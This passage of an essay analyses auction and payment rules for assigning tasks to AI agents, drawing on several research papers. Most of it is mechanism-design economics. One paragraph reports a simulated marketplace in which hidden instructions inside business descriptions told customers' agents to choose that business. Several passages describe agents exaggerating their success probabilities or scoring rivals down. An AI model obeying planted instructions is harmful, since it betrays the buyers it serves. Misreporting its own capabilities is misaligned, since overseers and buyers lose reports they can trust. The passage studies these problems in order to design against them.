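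In the two-sided auction that follows, the platform calculates value minus cost for each pair of client and agent, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total that fits within each agent's capacity. A client pays its agent's cost plus the loss its presence causes other clients. Suppose one agent can take one job at a cost of $2, and two clients value their jobs at $10 and $7. The first client gets the agent and pays $7, which is the $2 cost plus the $5 surplus the second client's job would have produced.

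This payment gives clients a reason to report their values honestly. In its abstract, *IEMAS* also promises truthful reporting of capabilities, but its proof covers only clients and assumes that agents report their costs honestly. It justifies this assumption on the grounds that the platform can calculate an agent's cost by counting its tokens and multiplying by a price. That works for a firm running its own models, but an independent operator's real cost also depends on its hardware and discounts, which the platform can't learn from a token count. In a simulation, honest agents earned more than agents that always bid high, always bid low or bid at random, but a strategic operator could bid in many other ways.

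The tests used small Llama and Qwen models on the researchers' own machines. On CoQA, a set of multi-turn conversations, *IEMAS* averaged a cost of 6.9, compared with 9.5 for the cheapest alternative, a saving of 27%. The paper's headline saving of 35% is relative to a more expensive alternative. On HotpotQA, a set of reasoning questions, the saving was 16%, and on QuAC, another set of conversations, *IEMAS* cost 3% more than the cheapest alternative. Much of the CoQA saving came from sending follow-up questions to the agent that had already stored the conversation. The platform had a record of where each conversation was stored, so the agents didn't have to report it.

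### Scoring plans

A buyer can judge a bidder's plan before work starts. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four Qwen3 models of different sizes bid for search and coding tasks by writing short plans. The system estimates a bid's cost from the plan's length and the model's token price, because longer plans tend to lead to longer runs. It estimates value from the plan's entropy and from scores of 0 to 5 given by all four models, including the one that wrote the plan. Entropy measures how uncertain the bidding model was about each next word as it wrote.

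The plan with the best balance of value and cost wins provisionally. Models cheaper than the provisional winner then receive winning and losing plans from similar past tasks, and can submit a better plan.

This system solved 67.3% of the search tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest model alone, and 61.1% of the coding tasks, compared with 58.4%. The average price per token was 42% lower on search and 25% lower on coding, and the auction accounted for less than 1% of computing costs. Three routers that chose a model from the task description did not beat the largest model overall in either domain. The plans therefore seem to contain useful information that the task description lacks.

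The four models are again parts of one system and have nothing to gain from winning. An independent bidder could write a very short plan to look cheap, score itself 5 and score its rivals 0. Excluding self-assessments would stop it from inflating its own score, but Alazraki and colleagues found that this made the system perform worse. Fradkin and Krishnan do not consider the system a true market, because the agents never put a price on their own cost and chance of success.

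### A live trial with 50 tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan's own routing trial asked six models for a price, a success probability and a completion time. It scored each bid as follows:

Score = *p* × (value − price) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected cost

The model with the highest score submitted one patch. If the patch failed, a different model could make a second attempt. The penalty for failure rises with the stated probability *p*, which should discourage overconfidence. However, once *p* is above 25%, stating a higher probability always improves the score. The operator paid for all the computing and used the scores only to assign work, so these bidders were also components under its control.

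When the models saw their own track records before bidding, the system solved 28 of the 50 tasks. It solved 29 and 23 in two runs without track records, and the central router solved 27. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the weaker run mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and did badly. Track records might help with that problem, but the improvement over the weaker run was five tasks, and the two runs without track records differed by six.

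The first run's lead of five tasks over GPT-5.2 working alone is similarly uncertain. Both solved 18 tasks, only the bidding system solved another 11, and only GPT-5.2 solved another 6. If a coin flip had decided each of the 17 tasks that only one of them solved, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. At this rate of disagreement, a trial would need about 260 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten percentage points.

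Krishnan's follow-up on Strange Loop Canon, *Why Coase needs Hayek*, compared three arrangements on 15 coding, reasoning and writing tasks. Three competing models averaged 7.2 out of 10 for a total of $1.34. A single strong model also averaged 7.2, for $1.69, and a central model that delegated work to others averaged 6.7 for $5.33. Krishnan credits the competing models' result to different models retrying failed tasks, which a buyer could arrange without asking for bids.

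### Claims that nobody checks

Many agent markets let bidders describe themselves in free text. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents chose among agents representing restaurants or building contractors. The researchers tested manipulation by adding invented customer reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and fake credentials such as a Michelin Guide listing to businesses' descriptions. Other descriptions contained hidden instructions telling the customer's agent to pick that business. The paper reports systematic vulnerabilities to manipulation across the models tested.

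Customers' agents also chose badly for reasons unrelated to false claims. With every model, the agents favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good offer. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. When the agents instead received the three best matches directly, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

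These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The closest newer test is *Agent Bazaar* (2026), which had three frontier models act as buyers facing dishonest sellers with many fake identities. It concludes that agents fail to regulate themselves in such markets. However, fake identities are a different problem from fake credentials, so the test doesn't show whether newer models are better at rejecting false claims.

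A buyer can reduce these risks by ranking bids on prices and past results and ignoring any credential it cannot verify. If an agent has to read proposals, the buyer can hold them until the deadline and shuffle them, so that replying first gives no advantage.

### When asking is worth more than measuring

The value of asking bidders depends on their private information, which Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) varied experimentally in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*. They propose an auction in which independent sellers state a cost and the probability that the buyer will accept their answer. In their tests, small trained predictors stood in for the sellers of 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

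On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the best central router scored 0.783 on a measure of quality averaged over a range of costs. The auction scored 0.785 when the sellers' predictors saw only the question, and up to 0.789 when they could also look up results on ten similar questions. When the correct outcome made up 10% of each seller's forecast, the score rose to 0.900. Real sellers do not have the correct outcome, so the 0.900 only shows how much the auction would gain from much better private knowledge. A buyer could also keep its own records of results on similar questions.

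Measuring average performance by type of task can capture most of the available value. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) simulated an auction among 110 models. Sending each group of similar tasks to the model that did best on that group achieved 89.4% of the best possible value. The auction did better, especially where the groups poorly predicted which model would do best on a task. The fixed assignment achieved only 64.0% on its worst group, while two versions of the auction achieved at least 93.0% on every group. Auction analyses like this one usually assume bidders know their own value for a task, but current agents often do not.

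The information also has to be worth more than it costs. In the ten-dollar example, forecasts from the overconfident version of B raised the average surplus from $7.00 to $7.20 per task. If each forecast costs 6% of B's $1 cost of doing the work, the buyer gains a net 14 cents per task. If it costs 32%, the share that Bai and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5's token estimates, the buyer loses 12 cents.

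Asking bidders for a success probability therefore makes the most sense in open markets, especially for new agents with no record. A firm assigning work among its own models can usually do better by measuring them. Chen and colleagues' design also spares the buyer from testing every new model, though it requires sending each task to every seller. But even a buyer with excellent quality records cannot see what an independent operator pays for computing, so it still needs to ask for a price.

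A buyer that is unsure whether to use bidders' stated probabilities can first collect them without using them to award work, and check whether they improve on predictions from its own records. Even if they do, agents may start to inflate their stated probabilities once these affect who wins.

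## Choosing how the winning price is set

The payment rule affects how close the price comes to the winning agent's cost. To isolate that effect, suppose for now that every agent is certain to complete the task, so only cost matters. In the ten-dollar example, B's cost is $1, A's is $2 and C's is $3.

### Why an agent should bid its cost under the second-price rule

The second-price rule pays the winner the lowest losing bid. It is also called the Vickrey auction, after the economist William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. If an agent with cost *c* bids less than the lowest rival bid, *m*, it wins, receives *m* and makes a profit of *m* − *c*. If it bids more than *m*, it gets nothing.

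Bidding above its cost, *c*, changes the outcome for an agent only if the lowest rival bid, *m*, lies between *c* and the agent's bid. The agent then loses a job that would have been profitable. Bidding below *c* changes the outcome only if *m* lies between the agent's bid and *c*, and the agent then wins a job that pays less than it costs. No other bid can do better than *c*, whatever the rivals do, so bidding *c* is a dominant strategy.

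If the three agents bid their costs, B wins and receives $2, for a profit of $1. Any bid below $2 would have earned B the same amount, but B would have lost the job by bidding $2.10. A could win by bidding 90 cents, but it would receive $1 for work that costs it $2.

*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2004) examines why economists like this rule and its extensions but few markets use them. One attraction is that bidders don't need to study their rivals. This is useful for small AI jobs, where estimating the agent's own cost can already take a large share of the budget.

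### How much to add under the first-price rule

Under the first-price rule, an agent has to bid above its cost to make a profit. A higher bid earns more if it wins but is less likely to win.

Suppose there are *n* agents whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of one another. Each agent knows its own cost and this range, but not the others' costs. Suppose also that rivals' bids rise in a straight line with their costs and reach 1 when the cost is 1. The chance that a given rival bids more than *b* is then proportional to 1 − *b*. The agent has to beat *n* − 1 rivals, so its average profit is proportional to:

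(*b* − *c*) × (1 − *b*)^(*n* − 1)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *b* = (*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*), which rearranges to:

*b*(*c*) = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*

This is also a straight line that reaches 1 when the cost is 1, so if all agents use it, each is responding as well as it can to the others. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can gain by changing only its own strategy. The margin shrinks as more rivals join. An agent with a cost of 0.4 should bid 0.7 against one rival, 0.6 against two and 0.46 against nine.

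With costs spread evenly between $0 and $4, the formula for three bidders becomes *c* + ($4 − *c*)/3.

| Agent | Cost | Second-price bid | First-price bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $1 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| A | $2 | $2.00 | $2.67 |
| C | $3 | $3.00 | $3.33 |

B wins and receives $2 under both rules. The payments match because the example's costs happen to equal the average values of the lowest, middle and highest of three draws from this range. If A's cost were $1.50, B would receive $1.50 under the second-price rule but still receive $2 under the first-price rule.

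### When both rules cost the buyer the same

The payments also match on average. On the scale from 0 to 1, the lowest of three costs averages 1/4 and the second-lowest averages 1/2. The second-price rule pays the second-lowest cost, so its average payment is 1/2. The first-price rule pays the winner's bid, which averages 1/4 + (3/4)/3 = 1/2. Under either rule, the winner's average profit is 1/4.

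This is a case of the revenue equivalence theorem, which also covers many other auction rules. The theorem assumes that agents know their own costs, that these costs are independent of one another, and that agents care only about average profit and have reached equilibrium. It also requires that the agent with the lowest cost always wins and that losers receive nothing. The first-price formula also assumes that all agents' costs come from the same range.

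AI bidders break several of these assumptions, including the assumption that bidders know their own costs. Fradkin and Krishnan say that market mechanisms work when agents can accurately price their own costs and constraints, but forecasts of token use are often far off. When forecasts are wrong, the lowest bid under either rule may come from the agent that most underestimated its cost.

An agent that serves many similar requests can learn its average cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) describes a second-price platform for this case. Each provider keeps a standing bid and can revise it after serving a request. The platform occasionally sends requests to qualified providers it has rarely used, paying them the maximum price, so that it learns their quality and they learn their costs. A provider that knows nothing about its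 rivals gets the best guaranteed result by bidding its average cost so far. An agent bidding on a single unusual job has no such average, so this approach doesn't help it.

Bidders' costs are also unlikely to be independent. If ten operators rent the same model and its provider raises the token price, all ten costs rise together. A difficult task raises everyone's costs too, though bidders that can see the task can take this into account.

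Agents also differ in their range of costs. If a small model usually costs less to run than a large one, and both operators know it, the small model's operator can add a bigger margin to its bid. It might bid $2.30 for a job that costs it $1.90 and lose to the large model's operator, who bids $2.20 at a cost of $2. The first-price rule then selects the higher-cost agent, whereas the second-price rule would have selected the small model. When cost ranges differ, either rule can be cheaper for the buyer.

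A risk-averse bidder accepts a smaller margin in return for a better chance of winning, which lowers first-price bids but does not affect the best second-price bid. Barkan and colleagues found that language models were somewhat risk-averse when accepting contracts. Finally, agents that are still learning how to bid may not be at an equilibrium, a problem we discuss later.

### Pricing several tasks at once

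A buyer may want to assign several tasks at once, and one agent may be able to do two of them together for less than they would cost separately. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, extends the second-price rule to this case. Agents report a cost for each task and each combination of tasks, and the buyer chooses the assignment with the lowest total. The buyer pays each winner the lowest total cost possible without that agent, minus the other winners' costs in the chosen assignment.

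Suppose the buyer wants a bug fixed and a set of tests written. If C does both, it only has to read the code once, which saves it $1.

| Agent | Fix | Tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | $5 | $7 |
| B | $4 | $1 | $5 |
| C | $3 | $3 | $5 |

The cheapest assignment gives the fix to A and the tests to B, for a total of $3. Without A, the cheapest assignment would give the fix to C and the tests to B, for $4. A is therefore paid $4 minus B's $1, or $3. Without B, the lowest total would be $5, so B is paid $5 minus A's $2, which is also $3.

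A makes a profit of $1, the amount by which its presence lowers the total cost, from $4 to $3. A's report cannot change the $4 total without A, so its profit is highest when the buyer chooses the assignment with the lowest true total. An accurate report leads the buyer to that assignment, so A does best by reporting honestly. With a single task, the rule gives the same payment as the second-price rule.

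However, the buyer pays $6 in total for work that costs $3, even though C offered to do both tasks for $5. The buyer cannot take C's offer afterwards, because agents that expected this would bid differently. Ausubel and Milgrom give an extreme example from a sale of two radio licences. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair but nothing for a single licence, and two others will each pay $2 billion for one. VCG gives the licences to those two for nothing, because neither one reduces what the remaining bidders could gain by taking part. If one of them dropped out, the government would receive $2 billion.

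These problems do not occur if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. In the example, C's saving from doing both tasks violates this condition. AI agents often have such savings because they can reuse stored context from their earlier work.

VCG also requires a lot of computation. Ten agents and 20 tasks allow 10²⁰ possible assignments. The payments work as intended only if the optimisation software finds the optimal assignment, though it can do this without checking every one. Bidders face a harder problem, since 20 tasks form more than a million combinations, and an agent that struggles to forecast the cost of one task cannot price every combination.

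*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR, a system that simplifies the bidding by having each provider report only its cost per unit of work. The platform calculates how much work each assignment would create, accounting for savings from stored context. It then solves the assignment problem once, and at most once more for each provider it has to pay. Truthful bidding remains the best strategy because reporting a higher cost never brings a provider more work. This could stop being true if the platform used an approximate solver.

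The second-price rule and VCG also require bidders to trust the auctioneer. In the single-task example, a buyer that has seen B's $1 bid could invent a rival bid of $1.01 and save 99 cents. *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) lists lying auctioneers and the exposure of sensitive information among the second-price rule's limitations. A truthful bid reveals the operator's cost, which the buyer could use in later negotiations.

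Cryptography can help prevent fake bids. Each bidder publishes a digital fingerprint of its bid before the deadline and reveals the bid afterwards. The buyer then cannot add a fake bid after seeing the real ones. It could still enter one in advance, but without knowing B's bid, it would risk undercutting B and winning its own auction. However, this procedure makes bidders' costs more public.

### The case for the first-price rule

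The first-price rule avoids the trust problem because the winner knows its own bid and can check the payment. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* adds that a bidder can avoid losing money on average, whatever its rivals do, simply by asking for more than its expected cost.

The paper studies a market in which agents pay for the right to answer a user's prompt and then earn a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. An agent's value for the prompt is its expected reward minus its expected cost. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the platform.

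When success is certain, this market gives agents the same payoffs as a procurement auction. If the ten-dollar task pays a $10 reward, it is worth $9 to B, $8 to A and $7 to C. If B pays $8 for the right to do the task, it keeps $2 before costs, the same as if it had sold the work for $2. The two differ when an agent can fail, because the agent in the prompt market has already paid for the right to do the task.

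The main objection to the first-price rule is that unequal margins can send work to the wrong agent. The price of anarchy measures this loss as the worst-case ratio of total surplus in equilibrium to the best achievable surplus. A value of 100% means that strategic bidding loses no surplus. If A wins the ten-dollar task instead of B, the surplus is $8 instead of $9, or 89% of the best possible.

Earlier research proved that if bidders are in equilibrium and bid no more than their values, a first-price auction for one item achieves on average at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best possible surplus, even when their values are related. If the values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*² (about 86.5%).

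The new result concerns markets in which the best agent has a close rival. Suppose the second-highest value is always at least a share *α* of the expected highest value. The guarantee becomes:

(1 − 1/*e*) + *α*/*e*

If the runner-up's value is always at least half the expected best value, the guarantee is about 82%. The winning bid cannot settle below half the expected best value, because at least two agents would value the prompt more than that and could gain by bidding slightly higher. This secures half of the surplus, and the older 63% guarantee applies to the other half, which gives 50% + 0.63 × 50%.

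Close rivals will sometimes be missing, so the paper also derives a weaker guarantee for markets where they are present most of the time. If two agents reach 90% of the expected best value on at least 90% of prompts, the guarantee stays at 63%. It rises to 74% with four such agents and to 84% with 16.

In the paper's simulated auction, the losses were much smaller than these limits allow. The researchers used recorded results on more than 30,000 prompts, estimated each model's chance of answering correctly, and set its cost in proportion to its size. They then searched for bidding strategies close to an equilibrium. With all 110 models bidding, the auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible surplus, and 98.8% even when the researchers made the search favour strategies that reduced the surplus. Using the single best model for every prompt achieved 78.1%.

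Smaller groups of models showed how much competition matters.

| Four models in the auction | Winner's bid below its value | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|
| Four similar general models | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four general models with different strengths | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Two general and two weaker models | 22.3% | 0.8% |
| One general and three weaker models | 29.1% | 5.1% |

The losses in the table come from the search that favoured bad outcomes. A second strong model cut the loss from 5.1% to 0.8%, even though half of the group was still weak. The paper's case for the first-price rule is therefore convincing when several good agents compete, but weaker for specialised work that only one agent does well.

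The simulations also suggest that values are close to independent once bidders have seen the prompt. The prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, and adding a rival's value explained only another 5 percentage points. However, the simulation estimated each model's success rate from similar prompts, which may make the prompt look more informative than it would be in a real market.

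First-price rules also suit chains of agents that sell work to each other. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), each agent buys an unfinished task, works on it and sells it to the next. Under the standard second-price rule, the next agent pays the second-highest bid while the seller receives the highest, so the platform must cover the difference. In a simulated translation chain with a $1 final reward, this subsidy reached 88 cents at a step with one bidder. The first-price rule needed no subsidy, but a lone bidder offered almost nothing, and earlier agents could not cover their costs. The market recovered when four agents competed at each step, and sometimes with only two.

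### What truthful rules still offer

A market can usually hire the right agent without getting honest reports from it. Under the first-price rule, B bids $2 when its cost is $1, and the buyer cannot tell how much of the bid is margin. Under the second-price rule, B has a reason to report its $1 cost. This matters to a buyer that wants to compare agents' true costs or know how much it could save by finding another competitor.

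The price-of-anarchy results also measure total surplus, not the buyer's share. In the group with one strong model, the auction lost only about 5% of the surplus, but the winner bid 29% below its value. These results depend on agents reaching an equilibrium. In one of the markets that Gemp and colleagues tested, agents answered 73.4% of questions successfully after learning to bid with one method and 40.0% with another. Agents can bid truthfully without predicting how rivals will behave, but they still have to discover that truthful bidding is the best strategy.

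*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a truthful auction to stop providers from using more computation than a task needs. In its example, a provider can answer questions with 70% accuracy at a cost of 25 cents or 90% accuracy at a cost of $1, and the user values each percentage point at 2 cents. The cheaper method creates a surplus of $1.15, and the expensive one creates 80 cents. With a 25% markup, however, the provider earns about 6 cents on the cheaper method and 25 cents on the expensive one. It chooses the expensive method because its only competitor is too weak to win the user away.

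In the proposed auction, each provider offers a quality and a price. The user pays the winner an amount that leaves the user with the same value the runner-up offered, which is 50 cents in this example. The winner keeps the rest of the surplus, so it now prefers the cheap method, which earns it 65 cents instead of 30. The total surplus rises from 80 cents to $1.15, but the user's share falls from 55 cents to 50, so an efficient auction can leave the user slightly worse off than an inefficient market.

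In theory, this auction achieves the full surplus as long as the platform can verify quality. In simulations with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, the market that charges for computation was up to 19% inefficient. The waste comes from charging for computation at a fixed markup, so this figure is not evidence against the first-price rule. A first-price auction in which providers commit to a quality and a total price would also remove the reason to waste computation.

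Rontogiannis and colleagues likewise compare their auction with fixed prices. Suppose two equally good providers have costs of 1 cent and 4 cents per unit but charge 6 and 7 cents. A user who picks the cheaper one pays 6 cents, but a second-price auction would lower the price to 4. In their experiments, the cheapest qualified provider's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the required quality. At the upper end, the buyer still pays far more than the provider's cost because no close rival exists.

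### Reserve prices and the platform's own model

In a procurement auction, a buyer can set a reserve price, which is the most it will pay. Suppose B is the only agent to bid on the ten-dollar task. Under the second-price rule, there is no losing bid to set the payment, and under the first-price rule, B could ask for almost $10. A reserve price of $4 would limit the payment to $4 under either rule. If all three agents bid under the second-price rule, a reserve price of $1.50 would reduce B's payment from $2 to $1.50.

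The risk is that no agent can do the work for that price. To find the best reserve price, the buyer can use each agent's virtual cost, the quantity that STAR also uses to choose providers:

Virtual cost = *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

*F*(*c*) is the probability that an agent's cost is *c* or less, and *f*(*c*) is the density of costs at *c*. The second term arises because a buyer willing to pay for higher-cost agents also pays more to lower-cost ones. If costs are spread evenly upwards from a minimum *a*, the virtual cost is 2*c* − *a*. The buyer should set the reserve price at the cost where the virtual cost equals the task's value.

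With three agents, costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a task worth 1, the best reserve price is therefore 0.5. The buyer's average gain rises from 0.50 to 0.53, but one task in eight goes undone, and the total surplus falls from 0.75 to 0.70. For the ten-dollar task with costs between $0 and $4, the virtual cost never exceeds $8, so the buyer should accept any cost up to $4. A lower reserve would, on average, lose the buyer more from undone tasks than it would save on price.

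Virtual costs can also change which agent wins. Suppose two agents each report a cost of $2, but the first agent's possible costs start at $0 and the second's start at $1.50. Their virtual costs are $4.00 and $2.50, so the buyer should favour the second agent. In a simulated workflow, the buyer paid 2.53 for work that cost 1.26 under a truthful rule that always chose the cheapest assignment. Under STAR, the buyer paid only 1.84, although the work cost slightly more, at 1.45. The providers in that test had very different cost distributions. With evenly spread costs, Liu and colleagues found savings of only 1.5% to 3.3%, most of which could be due to chance.

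A platform that lacks good cost data can enter its own model in the auction. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* proposes that the platform announce what its model is worth on each prompt and bid exactly that amount. In the ten-dollar example, if the platform's model could do the task for $2.50, no agent could win by asking for more. Unlike with an ordinary reserve price, the task always gets done, because the platform's model does it if no agent beats its bid.

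The platform's model also improves the surplus guarantee. If the model's value averages 80% of the best available, the guarantee rises from 63% to about 93%, even if the model is not a close rival on every prompt. The improvement in simulations was smaller because the markets already worked well. When each market contained the strongest model and five random rivals, the average surplus was about 98% of the best possible, even with a weak platform model. A platform model from the top half of the ranking mainly helped in the worst markets, raising the surplus from 94% to 96% when the search was biased toward bad outcomes.

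This proposal requires the platform to bid honestly. A platform that sees the other bids first could undercut them whenever it wanted the work, or overstate its model's value to raise what the winner pays. Announcing its bid in advance prevents the undercutting but not the overstatement, though a platform that overstates its model's value risks winning prompts that another agent would have served better.

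## Paying for results when an agent may fail

The price rules so far assume that every agent completes the task. When agents can fail, A again offers the highest surplus in the ten-dollar example, at $7.00, compared with $6.50 for C and $5.00 for B. The buyer wants A, but the costs and success probabilities used to calculate these surpluses come only from the agents' own reports.

### Why claimed quality makes a bad price

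One way to extend the second-price rule is to choose the agent with the highest stated surplus and pay it the value it promises minus the best surplus available without it. If everyone is honest, A promises $9.00 of value on average and C offers the next-best surplus, $6.50, so A receives $2.50. A makes a profit of 50 cents and the buyer keeps $6.50.

Suppose B, whose true success probability is 0.60, claims 0.95. B then appears to offer a surplus of $8.50, which beats A's $7.00. B wins and receives $9.50 − $7.00 = $2.50 whether or not it succeeds, for a gain of $1.50 after its $1.00 cost. The buyer gets work worth $6.00 on average and keeps only $3.50 after paying B. B would gain $2.00 if it claimed certainty. If all three agents claim certainty, the rule becomes an ordinary second-price auction on cost, and B wins.

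Paying only on success doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the agent with the highest stated surplus earned a fixed $3 for success and nothing for failure, B could still make an average of 80 cents by exaggerating. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, trace the problem to an assumption behind the second-price rule and VCG, that the buyer's value depends only on who gets the task. Here it also depends on the winner's actual reliability, which the buyer estimates from the winner's own report.

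### Paying for the value delivered

Porter and colleagues base the payment on the value the agent delivers rather than the value it promised. If the task is worth *V* and the best stated surplus among the other agents is *W*, the winner receives *V* − *W* if it succeeds and pays the buyer *W* if it fails.

| Winner | On success | On failure | Average payment | Cost | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
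| B, claiming 0.95 | $3.00 | −$7.00 | −$1.00 | $1.00 | −$2.00 |
| A, honest | $3.50 | −$6.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $0.50 |

In effect, A pays $6.50 for the job and collects $10 if it succeeds. The buyer ends up with $6.50 either way, because the winner carries all the risk. The market for prompts described earlier works similarly, except that the winner there pays its own bid.

The proof that honesty is the best strategy takes only a few lines. An agent with cost *c* and success probability *p* that wins the task makes an average profit of:

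*p*(*V* − *W*) − (1 − *p*)*W* − *c* = (*pV* − *c*) − *W*

If the agent wins, it expects to earn its true surplus minus *W*. If it loses, it earns nothing. Its own report affects only whether it wins, not how much it earns from winning. The agent is better off winning if its true surplus is above *W* and losing if it is below, and an honest report achieves both. This is true whatever the rivals report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. An honest agent never expects to lose money, and when all agents are honest, the one with the highest surplus wins.

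The rule gives agents no reason to report their chance of success and their cost as two separately accurate numbers. Agent A would receive the same contract if it reported a 95% chance and a cost of $2.50, because its stated surplus would still be $7.00. A buyer could get the same result by asking each agent for the most it would pay for the job.

The rule also discourages agents from failing on purpose. Once A has won, skipping the work would save it $2 but lose it $9 in expected payment. Porter and colleagues note that many of their results extend to deliberate failures for this reason. The same logic applies to how much an agent spends. Of the $1, $2 and $4 budgets considered earlier, the $2 budget gives A the highest profit and also maximizes total surplus, so the buyer does not need to collect a schedule of success probabilities.

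### Honest mistakes and large risks

If B sincerely but wrongly believes that it succeeds 95% of the time, it expects to make $1.50, wins the job and loses $2.00 on average. The rule gives B a reason to report its beliefs honestly, but doesn't correct mistaken ones. The buyer does slightly better than with an honest A, collecting $7.00 instead of $6.50, while total surplus falls from $7.00 to $5.00. B's operator bears the loss, provided it can pay $7 when B fails.

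Many current models are overconfident, so better payment rules may improve the choice of agent less than the proof suggests. Fradkin and Krishnan report that in later auctions, prompt wording changed models' bids more than the payment rule changed how accurately the auction assigned work.

Even an agent with an accurate estimate of its chance of success faces a large risk. Agent A makes $1.50 nine times in ten and otherwise loses $8.50. The proof assumes that agents aim only to maximize average profit, so a cautious operator might bid less than its true surplus or not bid at all.

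Porter and colleagues offer a gentler rule for buyers that can verify costs after the work. The buyer reimburses the winner's cost and gives every agent, including the losers, a small share of the surplus the winner delivers. With a 5% share, each of the three agents earns an average of 35 cents when A does the job. B could still win by exaggerating, but the surplus would then average $5.00, reducing B's share to 25 cents. If A fails, it loses only 10 cents. The three shares take $1.05 of the $7.00 average surplus, though a smaller percentage would cost less.

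This version has two weaknesses. An agent can be sure that honesty is its best strategy only if the others are honest too. The buyer also has to know the winner's real cost, which it usually cannot see when the operator is independent.

### Tasks that depend on each other

If the buyer values each task separately, it can apply the original rule to each one, but the rule can become very expensive when the buyer needs several tasks done together. In an example from Porter and colleagues, two tasks are worth $3 as a pair and nothing apart, and each of two agents can do only one of them, at no cost. If either agent is missing, the buyer gets nothing, so the rule pays each agent the full $3, and the buyer spends $6 on work worth $3.

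No formula can remove this problem in general. Porter and colleagues prove that when a task's value depends on which other tasks are completed, no rule can always make honesty a dominant strategy, choose the best assignment, and protect both the agents and the buyer from expected losses.

Chains of agents are also difficult because one agent's profit can depend on whether another is honest. In a second example, a delivery worth $20 needs two agents in sequence, each with a cost of $1 and a 50% chance of success. The second agent receives $18 if both succeed and pays $2 otherwise, even if the first agent fails and the second never starts. If the first agent is honest, the second makes an average profit of $2.50. If the first agent has no chance of success but claims 50%, the second loses $2 every time and would do better to claim that it cannot do the work. Honesty is therefore an agent's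 best strategy when the others are honest, but it is no longer a dominant strategy.

### Using buyers' experience

A buyer may have evidence that contradicts an agent's own report. In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014) describe a rendering company that keeps reporting a high success rate because it considers its images good enough for a film, but its client disagrees. They propose that every agent also rate the others' reliability and that the buyer combine these ratings, for instance in a weighted average.

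Agents can then win by rating their rivals too low. In one of the paper's examples, a task is worth 1 and two agents have no costs. Averaging both agents' ratings gives agent 1 a success probability of 0.7 and agent 2 a probability of 0.8, so agent 2 should win. If agent 1 changes its rating of agent 2 from 1 to 0, agent 2's average drops to 0.3 and agent 1 gets the task. Under a simple extension of Porter and colleagues' payment, agent 1 gains 0.1 from this lie.

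Ramchurn and colleagues remove the temptation by paying the losers too. Every agent's profit equals the surplus that the winner delivers, minus an amount that the agent's own report cannot change, so each agent gains when the buyer makes the best choice. But ensuring that every agent is willing to take part can be expensive. In a variant of the example where estimates can be as low as 0.3, it could cost the buyer an average of 1 for work worth 0.8. The proof also assumes that each agent treats the others' ratings as honest, which is doubtful if some bidders share an owner.

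More simply, a buyer with good records can ignore the agents' claimed success rates and use its own estimates. It then pays the winner its estimated value minus the best surplus available without it. If the records put A's success rate at 90%, A receives $2.50 whether it succeeds or fails, so it no longer risks a $6.50 bill. A should still report its cost honestly, because the estimate does not depend on anything it says.

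In return, the buyer gives up the use of whatever A knows about the particular task. A also earns the same from this job whether or not it tries, though its record will suffer if it doesn't. If the buyer's own estimates are wrong, the buyer bears the loss.

### Scoring price and promised quality

In a scoring auction, bidders promise a quality as well as a price, and a published formula turns the two into one score. Che (1993) analysed this method in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*. For the ten-dollar task, the formula could be $10 times the promised success rate, minus the price.

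A does best by promising the quality that scores highest after subtracting its cost, whatever its rivals do. With the three budgets above, that is a 90% success rate. Competition affects only A's price. Under a second-price rule, the winner must match the best losing score, so A matches C's $6.50 by delivering that success rate for $2.50. If the buyer instead holds the winner to its own offer, A adds a margin to its price. Che found that both rules give the buyer the same average benefit when the scoring formula reflects the buyer's true values. The buyer can do better with a formula that gives quality less weight than it is worth, because this reduces the advantage of the most efficient sellers. Like a low reserve price, such a formula sacrifices some surplus to lower the payment.

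A's $2.50 is the same payment that B exploited by claiming 0.95. Che's sellers, however, have to deliver the quality they promise. A buyer can measure whether a machine reaches a promised speed, but one attempt at a task can't show whether an agent had a 90% chance of success.

A promise about a batch of tasks is easier to enforce than a promise about one. If the contract requires at least eight successes in ten, A meets it 93% of the time and B 17% of the time. If it requires at least 80 in 100, A almost always meets it and B almost never does. Scoring auctions therefore suit long contracts for similar tasks better than single unusual jobs.

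### Paying for accurate probabilities

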